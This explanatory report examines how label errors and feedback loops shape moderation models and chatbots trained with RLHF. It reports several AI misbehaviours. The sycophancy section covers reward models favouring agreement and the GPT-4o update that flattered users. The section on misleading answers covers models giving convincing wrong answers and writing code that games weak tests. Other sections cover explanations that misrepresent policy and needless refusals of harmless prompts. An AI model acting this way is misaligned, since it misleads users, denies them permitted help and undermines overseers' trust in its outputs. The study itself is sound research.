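Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop on three tasks. The first was classifying small images, half of which showed dogs. The second was labelling people in photographs of activities such as cooking, limited to those in which 60–80% of the people were labelled female. In the third, a small language model completed sentences, and the researchers used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text.

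| Measurement | New labels from the model | Rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images labelled "dog" | 50% | 90 | Up 0.3 points |
| | 80% | 90 | Up 0.8 points |
| Share of people labelled female | 50% | 16 | From about 90% to 95% |
| | 80% | 16 | From about 90% to 97% |
| Quotation marks per text, words chosen partly at random | 80% | 13 | From 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, search for the likeliest text | 80% | 13 | From 2.5 to 5.7 |

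The image classifier barely drifted, and its accuracy rose by 1.6% to 2.4% because it had more data. A team that tracked only accuracy would therefore have seen steady improvement and missed the growing bias.

In the photographs, most of the distortion came before any feedback. The training labels were about 70% female, and the first model's predictions were about 90% female. The loop then widened this 20-point gap by another five to seven points. With an initial error that large, the theorem sets no limit below 100%. The loop also worked in the other direction, and where most people in the training data were male, the models labelled an even larger share male.

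With the method that generates the most likely text, the number of quotation marks rose above the theoretical limit. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the method not being guaranteed to meet the calibration condition. They also found that toxicity fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with this method, although 23% of the original texts were toxic. Feedback can therefore make a model look safer while moving it further from the human data.

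### Why matching the label frequencies helps

Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference with photographs of women in healthcare. Suppose two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors, and the pictures give no way to tell them apart. The most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. When its labels enter the next training set, the share of women labeled as nurses rises above two-thirds. A model that labeled a random two-thirds of them as nurses would leave the share unchanged, but it would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the most accurate classifier.

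The dog classifier was stable even though it always chose the most likely label. Earlier research had found that models that fit nearly every training example, including unusual ones, often reproduce the training data's label frequencies on new items. Taori and Hashimoto tested this idea by overtraining the language model. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but a quarter of the five-word sequences in the model's output came from the training data.

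Suppose reviewers would label 60% of ambiguous jokes of a certain kind as violations. A classifier with a 50% threshold labels all of them as violations. If 80% of the next labels come from the classifier and 20% from people, 92% of these jokes in the new training set are labeled as violations, and a contested category looks settled. Removing a random 60% of the jokes would keep the rate stable but would be unfair to users. The company could avoid the problem by storing the probability for training and using the threshold only to decide each case.

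That works only if the probability is realistic. The LLM scores that Liu and colleagues and Yadav examined were often far too extreme, and storing such scores would preserve the model's overconfidence.

### When users adapt to the model

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, studied a loop in which people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. In their main example, university applicants learn what last year's model accepted and prepare accordingly. The model then labels those applicants, and the university trains next year's model on these labels and a smaller number of human labels.

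In one of Xie and Zhang's illustrations, a training set has two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four new applicants adapt to the model, which labels all four as qualified, although one isn't. Adding these four and two human-labeled examples, one qualified and one unqualified, raises the share labeled qualified from 50% to 70%, so the next model accepts more people. Xie and Zhang proved that, under their assumptions, the acceptance rate rises in every round and approaches 100% if there are too few human labels. In their simulations, this happened on many datasets with one human label for every 20 model labels.

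A moderation filter could loosen in the same way. Users reword their posts until the filter allows them, the system records "does not violate", and the next model learns to allow similar posts. Xie and Zhang assume that applicants become better qualified when they adapt. Swapping a letter in a slur does not make a post less hateful, so wrong labels might accumulate faster in moderation. But they also assume that the model labels everyone it judges, and a platform that sends doubtful posts to human reviewers would catch some of the evasions.

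### Evidence from deployed systems

The limits on bias and the rising acceptance rate are theoretical results. The image, text, hospital and admissions studies simulated the loop, some of them with real data. No platform appears to have published a study that follows a live moderation model through several rounds of training and measures how much of the model's error came from its own earlier labels. The LLM papers of 2025 and 2026 don't provide this measurement either, though some describe systems in which such a loop could form.

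TikTok trains its live models on its labels. Chen and colleagues report that the labeller caught 65.3% of clickbait when half of its flags were correct, compared with 57.4% for the live model, and infer that the live model could benefit from the labeller's labels. They did not report how the live model performed after training on them.

The clearest case from production involves image matching. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone. Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image that the company had wrongly added to a bank of forbidden content. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, found that this mistake had led to mass removals of the cartoon. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the image in the bank until the Board took up the case. The user in Colombia had lost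 an appeal, in which the second reviewer cited a different rule from the first.

This case shows that a single human mistake can be repeated automatically, and that about 210 correct decisions by later reviewers can fail to change the stored label. It didn't involve a model retraining on its own errors, because a matching bank doesn't learn. Meta says in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, a page updated in June 2023, that most of its banks have automated alerts for unusual numbers of appeals, and that some teams also pause enforcement on an image after a few successful appeals. Meta declined to publish error rates for individual banks, arguing that they could cause confusion without more context, so outsiders can't tell how often mistakes are repeated this way.

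Updating a model that scores toxicity can change the scores even when the text stays the same. Google updated Perspective API without giving users a way to keep the old version. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when researchers rescored a public set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark changed. A company that uses one model to grade another needs to rule out changes in the grading model before it concludes that a feedback loop has made its system better or worse.

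### When errors fade

The loop can also reduce a bias once engineers remove its cause. With d at zero, each round multiplies the remaining bias by a. If 80% of labels are copied from the model, a five-point bias falls to four points, then 3.2, and halves about every three rounds. The bias halves every round if 50% are copied, and never shrinks if all of them are.

Training a moderation model on another model's labels isn't always worse than training it on human labels. TikTok reports an F1 score of 0.73 for purely manual labels on sexually suggestive content and 0.81 for its best combination of labelling models. If the two figures are comparable, a smaller model trained on the automated labels would start from better data, except in any language or region where the labelling models do worse than people.

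A moderation model's mistakes are more likely to be corrected when it flags harmless posts than when it misses harmful ones. Some of the wrongly flagged posts go to the review queue, where reviewers can clear them, and users whose posts the model removes can appeal. When the model confidently classifies a harmful post as harmless, the post isn't sent for review and its author has no reason to complain. Unless another user reports the post or a quality check selects it, the next model won't learn from the mistake.

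## How raters' errors shape a chatbot's behaviour

Human judgements train both the moderation model and the chatbot, so raters' mistakes can change what the chatbot writes. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers then train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

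Raters take part only in the first step. The reward model then scores far more answers than people could read, so any bias it learned from the raters affects every score.

### From a slight preference to a habit

The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

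Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans, all of them weak. Half its answers flatter the user and half point out the main flaw. Raters choose flattery in 55% of comparisons, so the reward model scores flattering answers 0.2 points higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized form of training in which

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(training pressure × score difference)

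Training pressure is how hard engineers push the chatbot towards high scores and away from its original behaviour.

| Training pressure | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore become something the chatbot does almost every time. The same figures would apply if raters chose a needless refusal over a helpful answer 55% of the time.

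As with moderation labels, occasional random mistakes do less damage, because they narrow the gap between two answers' scores without changing which one scores higher.

A lopsided result moves the scores more than a close one, so the kind of answer that wins most comparisons can still have the lower average score. Suppose raters compare flattery with ten honest answers. They prefer flattery to nine of them 60% of the time, but the tenth is so useful that 99% of raters prefer it to flattery. Flattery wins about 54% of all comparisons, yet the honest answers score slightly higher on average.

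### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models encourage sycophancy by adding a mistaken suggestion or objection from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

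The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less common on the others.

This experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from raters, since a reward model can make mistakes of its own. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. They expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, though they did not test this. Chatbot users do this when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

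OpenAI used such clicks to train an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

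The update changed several things at once, including the use of user feedback and memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering one two points higher. If user ratings have 20% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If user ratings have 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points.

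OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good before launch, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who received the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose a fault in those ratings.

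In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI didn't say in either account how much of the change came from user ratings, and in the later one it called its diagnosis an early assessment. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

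### Needless refusals

Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse some requests, but it can also make the chatbot refuse harmless ones, such as someone asking how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, measured this at OpenAI with three versions of a large model. The first was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. The second was also trained on safety scores from 1 to 7, given by raters who had labelled similar prompts for months. The third replaced those scores with an automated grader, described below. Researchers then judged the answers without knowing which version had written them.

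| Safety training | Safe prompts answered | Answers without disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Human safety labels | 84.7% | 100% |
| Automated grader | 97.0% | 97.3% |

Including human safety labels in the reward model's training data eliminated all the disallowed content in this test but raised refusals of safe prompts from about 2% to 15%. The labels made up only about 1% of that data.

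An earlier model trained with human labels refused every safe prompt in the test. Mu and colleagues found that the comparisons for safe prompts included too few low-ranked refusals. Refusals won in the comparisons for dangerous prompts, but the reward model had few examples from which to learn to score them lower on safe ones. This can happen even if every label is correct.

Some labels reflected raters' own assumptions. For prompts about self-harm, some raters preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

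Raters may also have to choose between two bad answers. For Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset, crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful answers and then picked the more harmful of two, without being given a definition of harm. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled a random sample of about 4,200 of the answers workers had judged less harmful. Only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or helpfully explained the problem. 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a repetition of the question, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

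The researchers then trained three older models on the dataset. Models trained only on its helpfulness comparisons refused about 0.1% of safe prompts, while those also trained on its harmlessness comparisons refused 16–34%. One of these, GPT-2, refused 92% of safe prompts containing the term "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older". Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have counted some answers that expressed confusion rather than caution.

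Newer work finds needless refusals even when the training labels are right. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training on toxic prompts paired with refusals raised the refusal rate for harmless but alarming-looking prompts above 20%. The paper's explanation is that a model that learns to refuse one prompt becomes more likely to refuse others it represents similarly. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that models learn to refuse harmless wording that appeared in harmful examples. For example, if many dangerous requests in the training data ask for "a step-by-step guide", the model may start to refuse other requests for guides. Correcting the raters' labels would not prevent these refusals, but adding harmless requests with the same wording, paired with good answers, might.

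The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that such refusals have become less prominent. It attributes the refusals partly to developers' guidelines for their training data, and says developers have since gained more control over their models and built tests for needless refusal.

### Wrong answers that look right

On a difficult question, raters may reward an answer that looks correct but isn't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

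| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct barely rose. The model trained to answer questions about passages invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The model trained to write programs produced code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people wrote for it. The researchers had rewarded similar behaviour in training. People in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

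Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned how realistic the training was, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model received no passage, so it could only reward answers that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training for the general reward model with complete passages, a newer chatbot model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced the missing-information problem, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other details of the setup. They did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two experiments.

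The original researchers replied to the critique in a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argued that training outside the largest companies often uses shortened texts, and that real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

People in the 2024 experiment accepted more wrong answers after the chatbot was trained. The passage experiments show that this can happen when neither the chatbot nor the reward model has access to the facts, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. A company could create similar conditions by asking raters to judge summaries of documents they don't have time to read.

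### Explanations that fit the label

Rewarding a model for the correct final label has a related weakness, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model reached it. When Liu and colleagues rewarded moderation models at Meta only for matching the final label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some contained almost nothing before the final "true" or "false". The models appeared to make fewer factual errors, but largely because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

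Models that had first learned from worked examples kept a clear structure, but some justified the correct label with plausible reasons that misrepresented the policy. This is a problem for a reviewer who uses the explanation to check the decision, since a convincing explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the decision.

Liu and colleagues responded by rewarding the model equally for the right label, the required format, an explanation of suitable length, and good reasoning. An LLM or a person scored the reasoning against a rubric, a list of specific criteria such as whether the model had compared two profile pictures correctly.

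On one task, the open model Qwen 3 8B had an F1 score of 0.49 when rewarded for label and format. Its score stayed at 0.49 when the researchers added the length reward and rose to 0.61 when they added the rubric. A second model scored 0.47, 0.54 and 0.60. The rubric looks useful, even though the uncertainty ranges for the first and last scores overlap for both models. These scores measure only the labels, and a better label doesn't prove that the explanation is the model's real reason for it.

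Equal weighting also means that errors by the judge affect the score as much as errors in the labels. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, a model can earn 0.75 by giving the wrong label with reasoning the judge approves, or the right label with reasoning the judge rejects.

### Replacing raters with rules and AI judges

An AI model can also take over the rater's job of comparing answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, the model compares answers using written principles. Mu and colleagues object that general principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, leave the model to decide what counts as harmful.

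Their automated grader uses much narrower rules. It estimates the probability that each of a set of statements about an answer is true, for example that the answer contains a short apology or criticizes the user. The chatbot's reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability that each statement is true)

Engineers fit the weights so that, on a prompt the chatbot should refuse, a brief and polite refusal scores higher than a judgmental one, and both score higher than disallowed content. When the policy changes, they can edit the statements instead of collecting thousands of new labels. In the comparison above, this method avoided most of the needless refusals seen with human labels but let through slightly more disallowed content.

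The method still depended on researchers to write the rules and to label 518 answers for tuning the grader's instructions. The method also needed a capable grader. The largest model they tried averaged 94% accuracy on those answers, and the smaller ones averaged 75%, 68% and 44%. Chatbots trained with weaker graders refused more safe prompts.

Developers can also combine written principles with human ratings. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it considered whether answers followed its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, as well as whether users liked them. Some AI judges learn their standards from human ratings, as did the reward models that favoured sycophantic answers in the study by Shapira and colleagues.

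*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) presents a method intended to make the judge's work easier to check. An LLM records facts about the prompt and the answer, such as the topic, whether the user wants instructions, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn these facts into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which answer is better. Anyone can repeat the last two steps without rerunning the LLM.

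After training on these labels, a chatbot refused 40.8% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, down from 45.2%. Its refusal rate for toxic prompts also fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.0%. In an exploratory comparison, the rate of needless refusals was about three percentage points higher when the LLM had interpreted the prompt separately for each answer instead of once for both. The study doesn't settle whether written rules work better than asking the LLM for a direct judgement, because the rule-based system chose the pairs of answers used to compare the two methods.

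The rules can also be wrong. One rule counts any useful answer as "harmful compliance" if the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method. If the LLM classified a question about storing bleach safely under a sensitive topic such as chemistry, a helpful answer would get the lowest rank and a refusal would count as justified. A human rater might notice the mistake, but the system would repeat it for every similar question. However, a person who reads the rule can find the fault and correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder with a mistaken assumption shared by hundreds of raters.

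An AI judge, like a human reviewer, can be consistent and still be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study of two judges in commercial use that gave almost the same results when rerun, even though the order of the answers strongly influenced those results. Failures can also cluster in important cases. When Lyu and Rahmani tested their LLM on 200 prompts, it failed to produce a usable record for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm.

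AI judges remove some human errors, such as those caused by fatigue or by raters applying the same rule differently. But people's mistakes can still enter through the principles, the judge's training or the labels used to test it, and the judge adds mistakes of its own. Using similar judges to train and test a chatbot can hide these mistakes. Mu and colleagues recognized this risk because their automated evaluation reused the grader's statements, so they also had people check the results.

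*The Alignment Veto* (2025) shows how much a faulty judge can distort a test. The study used a small LLM to detect refusals in the output of 26 models, as part of research into whether safety training makes models withhold cultural knowledge. Using a second check validated against human judgements, the researchers found that 36.5% of the 218,901 answers labelled as refusals probably weren't refusals. Most of the effect was in one model, FANAR-1.9B, which tended to give long, hedged and off-topic answers. After correction, the apparent loss from its safety training fell from 20.5% to 1.9%. A developer who relied on the original labels would have tried to make this model less cautious, when its main problem was that it didn't answer the question.

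## Finding and correcting errors in the labels

The faulty refusal labels came to light because researchers ran a second check on them. A company can test its moderation labels in a similar way, by having people review a random sample of past decisions. A full audit has seven steps:

1. Auditors draw a random sample from every route through the pipeline, including the messages that the system allowed automatically.
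2. They review the sample without seeing the model's answer, its score or the route each message took.
3. A second person repeats part of the work independently. This part should include everything the first person flagged and a random selection of what they passed, mixed together so that the second person can't tell which is which.
4. A policy expert adjudicates the disputes.
5. The team corrects the wrong labels and looks for others with the same cause, such as a clause in the policy that several reviewers misread.
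6. Engineers retrain the model on the corrected labels.
7. They compare the old and new models on a gold set that nobody has used for training, setting thresholds or rewriting prompts.

The last step works only if the corrected audit items stay out of the gold set, because the new model was trained on them. Pinterest publishes its gold set in fixed versions and ties each label to a version of the policy, as Tian and colleagues describe. A model finds new items by picking out content unlike anything already in the set. This keeps the set up to date, but engineers then have to test both models on the same version, or the new items could change the score. The set also has a far larger share of rare and borderline cases than the live platform, so the company needs the random sample to measure how common violations are.

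### How many violations the pipeline missed

Suppose a service automatically allowed 10 million messages last week. Auditors sample 3,000 of them and find six violations, a rate of 0.2%, which suggests that the service missed 20,000 violations. But with a count this small, another sample of the same size could easily have contained three or ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07% to 0.43%, or roughly 7,000 to 44,000 missed violations.

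The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many violations the auditors find. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, they would need to find about 96 violations. At this rate, that means reviewing 48,000 messages, which would take 480 hours at 100 messages an hour. If they found none in 3,000 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 misses.

### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

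These figures assume that the auditors labelled all 3,000 messages correctly. Two rates measure the auditors' accuracy: sensitivity, the share of violations they flag (equivalent to a classifier's recall), and specificity, the share of harmless messages they pass.

Even an auditor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity can greatly overestimate the number of missed violations. In a sample of 3,000 messages with six or seven violations, this auditor would flag about six of the violations and about 30 harmless messages. The observed rate would be 36 in 3,000, or 1.2%. Without correcting for the auditor's errors, a team would report 120,000 misses in 10 million messages.

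Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from LLMs:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.2%, which lowers the estimate from 120,000 misses to about 22,500.

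The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the company also has to estimate. If the specificity is 99.2%, the true rate is 0.45%, and if it is 98.8%, the true rate is zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless test items. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues, who measure violation rates at Pinterest, size their validation samples by the number of harmless items. They also draw those samples the same way as the main sample. A gold set full of borderline cases would make a labeller's specificity look worse than it is on ordinary traffic.

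*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) had the same difficulty when it used a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, where the rate was near one in a thousand. It applied the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had selected, 78% of which were real cases.

For the audit in the example, a second review takes much less work than 38,000 test items. If the second reviewer also has 99% specificity and the two make unrelated mistakes, the second will wrongly confirm, on average, fewer than one of the 30 harmless messages. An expert can then settle the disputes. Repeating the review of the other 2,964 messages would do little to measure sensitivity, because on average they contain less than one missed violation. The company can measure it better by mixing known violations from the gold set into the auditors' queue and counting how many they catch. If they catch 90%, the company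 can divide the six confirmed violations by 0.9.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when a labeller finds almost nothing. In one test in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no defects in the work of AI agents, although people confirmed 23. With an observed rate of zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero or less. The correction also becomes unstable when a labeller is barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If an LLM flags 60% of violations and 50% of harmless messages, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimated true rate.

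The same paper considers another method, which starts from people's labels and uses the LLM only to adjust them:

estimate = people's rate in the audit + weight × (LLM's rate in a larger sample − LLM's rate in the audit)

Suppose people find violations in 0.20% of audited messages, while the LLM flags 1.0% of those messages and 1.1% of a much larger sample. The estimate adds a weighted share of the difference between the LLM's two rates to the rate people found. With a weight of 0.2, it is 0.20% + 0.2 × (1.1% − 1.0%) = 0.22%. The LLM flags far too many messages in both samples, so subtracting one rate from the other removes most of the excess. Analysts choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise, which is near zero when the LLM's labels barely correlate with people's.

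### Weighting items by their chance of selection

An audit that covers every route has to sample some routes more heavily than others. Each sampled message then gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, so if auditors check one in 40 automatic removals, each checked removal counts as 40. The table adds three invented routes to the earlier example and assumes correct labels.

| Route | Messages | Sampled | Violations found | Each stands for | Estimated violations |
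|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed automatically | 10,000,000 | 3,000 | 6 | 3,333 | 20,000 |
| Removed automatically | 20,000 | 500 | 470 | 40 | 18,800 |
| Allowed by a reviewer | 14,000 | 700 | 21 | 20 | 420 |
| Removed by a reviewer | 6,000 | 300 | 255 | 20 | 5,100 |

The weighted violation rate is 0.44%. Without weights, the 752 violations among 4,500 messages would give a rate of 17%. The pipeline removed about 54% of violations, though the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 75% because of the uncertainty about the table's first row. It also removed about 2,100 harmless messages.

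Pinterest uses weights within a single daily sample. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that went to violating content, so a violation with a million views counts far more than one with ten. They set each item's chance of selection in proportion to

views × (model's risk score + a small constant)

An LLM labels the sample, and people check a random subset of its labels. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. The weights keep the estimate accurate even if the scores are poor. In a simulation with badly degraded scores, the average estimate was within 0.3% of the true value, though the confidence interval was 63% wider.

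Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few items with a tiny chance of selection had very large weights, so each estimate depended on whether the sample included them.

In that simulation, most violations had high risk scores. The violations a filter allows are often ones it scored low, so risk scores may help less in finding them. Suppose auditors sample 1,500 messages from the 100,000 highest-scoring allowed messages and 1,500 from the other 9.9 million. They find 45 violations in the first sample and two in the second. Scaled up to the full groups, the 45 represent 3,000 misses and the two represent 13,200, so two messages account for most of the estimate.

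If the auditors had sampled only the first group, weighting could not have corrected the estimate, because each weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection, and that chance would have been zero for the other 9.9 million messages. This is the problem of selective labels again, and it can arise by accident, for example if an audit tool skips languages that no auditor reads or messages that users have since deleted. Pinterest's small constant prevents it for items with very low scores, and items without a score get a substitute such as the day's median. Items that nobody viewed still have no chance of selection. That doesn't matter for measuring views, but if engineers reuse the sample to train a classifier, the training data will lack those items.

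### Searching for suspect labels

An audit of a few thousand items can show how often labels are wrong, but it leaves most of the wrong ones in place. Confident learning is a method of searching the whole training set for them by comparing each label with a model's prediction:

1. Engineers divide the labelled items into several parts and score each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges a label it has learned from.
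2. They calculate the model's average confidence in each label. Suppose items labelled "violates" get an average 70% chance of being violations, and items labelled "does not violate" get an average 90% chance of being harmless.
3. These averages become the cut-offs. A "does not violate" label is suspect if the model gives the item at least a 70% chance of being a violation. A "violates" label is suspect if the model gives the item at least a 90% chance of being harmless.
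4. The number of suspects of each kind gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers make each mistake. Engineers can then delete the suspect labels or have people review them.

A separate cut-off for each label helps when a model's confidence is generally lower for one label than the other. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used a simpler version of this method to search for wrong labels.

Deleting suspect labels automatically is risky because the model may have learned the majority's view. Suppose a training set holds 100 labels for jokes like the one about Emeka. Five come from Nigerian reviewers, who flag the jokes, and 95 come from other reviewers, who pass them. The model learns that such jokes have a 95% chance of being harmless, which is above the cut-off, so all five flags become suspect. If engineers delete them, they remove all evidence of the disagreement from the training set.

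People often disagree about labels for reasons other than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. They disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than 25% of those disagreements. A tool that deleted every minority label would mostly delete reasonable opinions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a way to test beforehand whether a task behaves as if it had one correct answer or as if people's answers differed in consistent ways. In the second case, the paper suggests modelling individual views or the spread of labels.

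The method also tends to miss errors that the model itself makes. If reviewers copied an earlier model's mistakes, a new model trained on their labels will probably predict the same wrong labels.

A safer use of the list is to decide which labels people review first. They can also review a random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the tool missed. Suppose the tool marks 500 of 10,000 labels as suspect, and reviewers find that 40% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the sample. That implies 200 errors on the list and about 190 among the other 9,500 labels, so the tool found only about half of the errors.

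### What appeals reveal

Users also find errors when they appeal. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through the platforms' own systems, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users choose which decisions to appeal, so the share of all decisions that were wrong may differ.

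Meta received 2.25 million complaints about Facebook removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored 786,034 items, or 35%. The restoration rate varied widely with the reason for removal. These rates are approximate because some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 94 |
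| Spam | 4 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 14 | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 21 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 23 | 17 |

People often appealed removals for hate and bullying but seldom won. Nudity accounted for 28% of all restored items and hateful conduct for only 3%. If engineers used successful appeals as training data, the model would learn a lot about permitted nudity and very little about permitted uses of a slur.

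Most people whose posts a platform wrongly removes probably never get them back. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten removals worldwide was a mistake, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that the share on Facebook was still around 9% in mid-2026. If one in ten of Facebook's 23.8 million EU removals was wrong, about 2.4 million were mistakes, three times the number of items restored. This comparison is rough because it applies a later, worldwide error rate to the EU. Meta also notes that some restored items had not been removed by mistake, and that some wrongly removed items are never restored.

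Few appeals may also mean that the appeal form is hard to find. The law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) advises companies to simplify reporting and appeals in response to the European Commission's preliminary findings.

Appeals about content that a platform left up come from different people than appeals about removals. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned 59% of the decisions it could review between April 2025 and March 2026. The rate was 63% for content left up and 52% for content removed. But its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed disputes about content left up. They won 68% of them, and one group, which reported mostly hate speech in Slovak, won 84% of its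 disputes. These cases are good evidence that platforms miss hate speech in Slovak, but they can't show whether platforms do worse in Slovak than in a language where no organisation collects examples.

The Centre also decided 7,378 disputes in the user's favour because the platform had not supplied the content. Nobody had reviewed these posts or accounts, so the decisions are useless as labels. Counting them as mistakes would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

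Weighting can't correct for any of this, because nobody knows how likely each user was to appeal. A company can still learn a lot from an overturned decision if it records whether the reviewer made a mistake, the user supplied new facts or the policy changed. To find out how many mistakes appeals leave uncorrected, it also has to audit a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

### Warning signs between audits

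Some changes in routine figures should prompt a closer look before the next full audit.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree more often after the model's suggestions appear on their screens | They are copying the same suggestions | Hide the suggestions in a random share of cases and compare |
| Overturned decisions cluster in a few languages | The model or the reviewers handle those languages badly | Audit random samples in every language |
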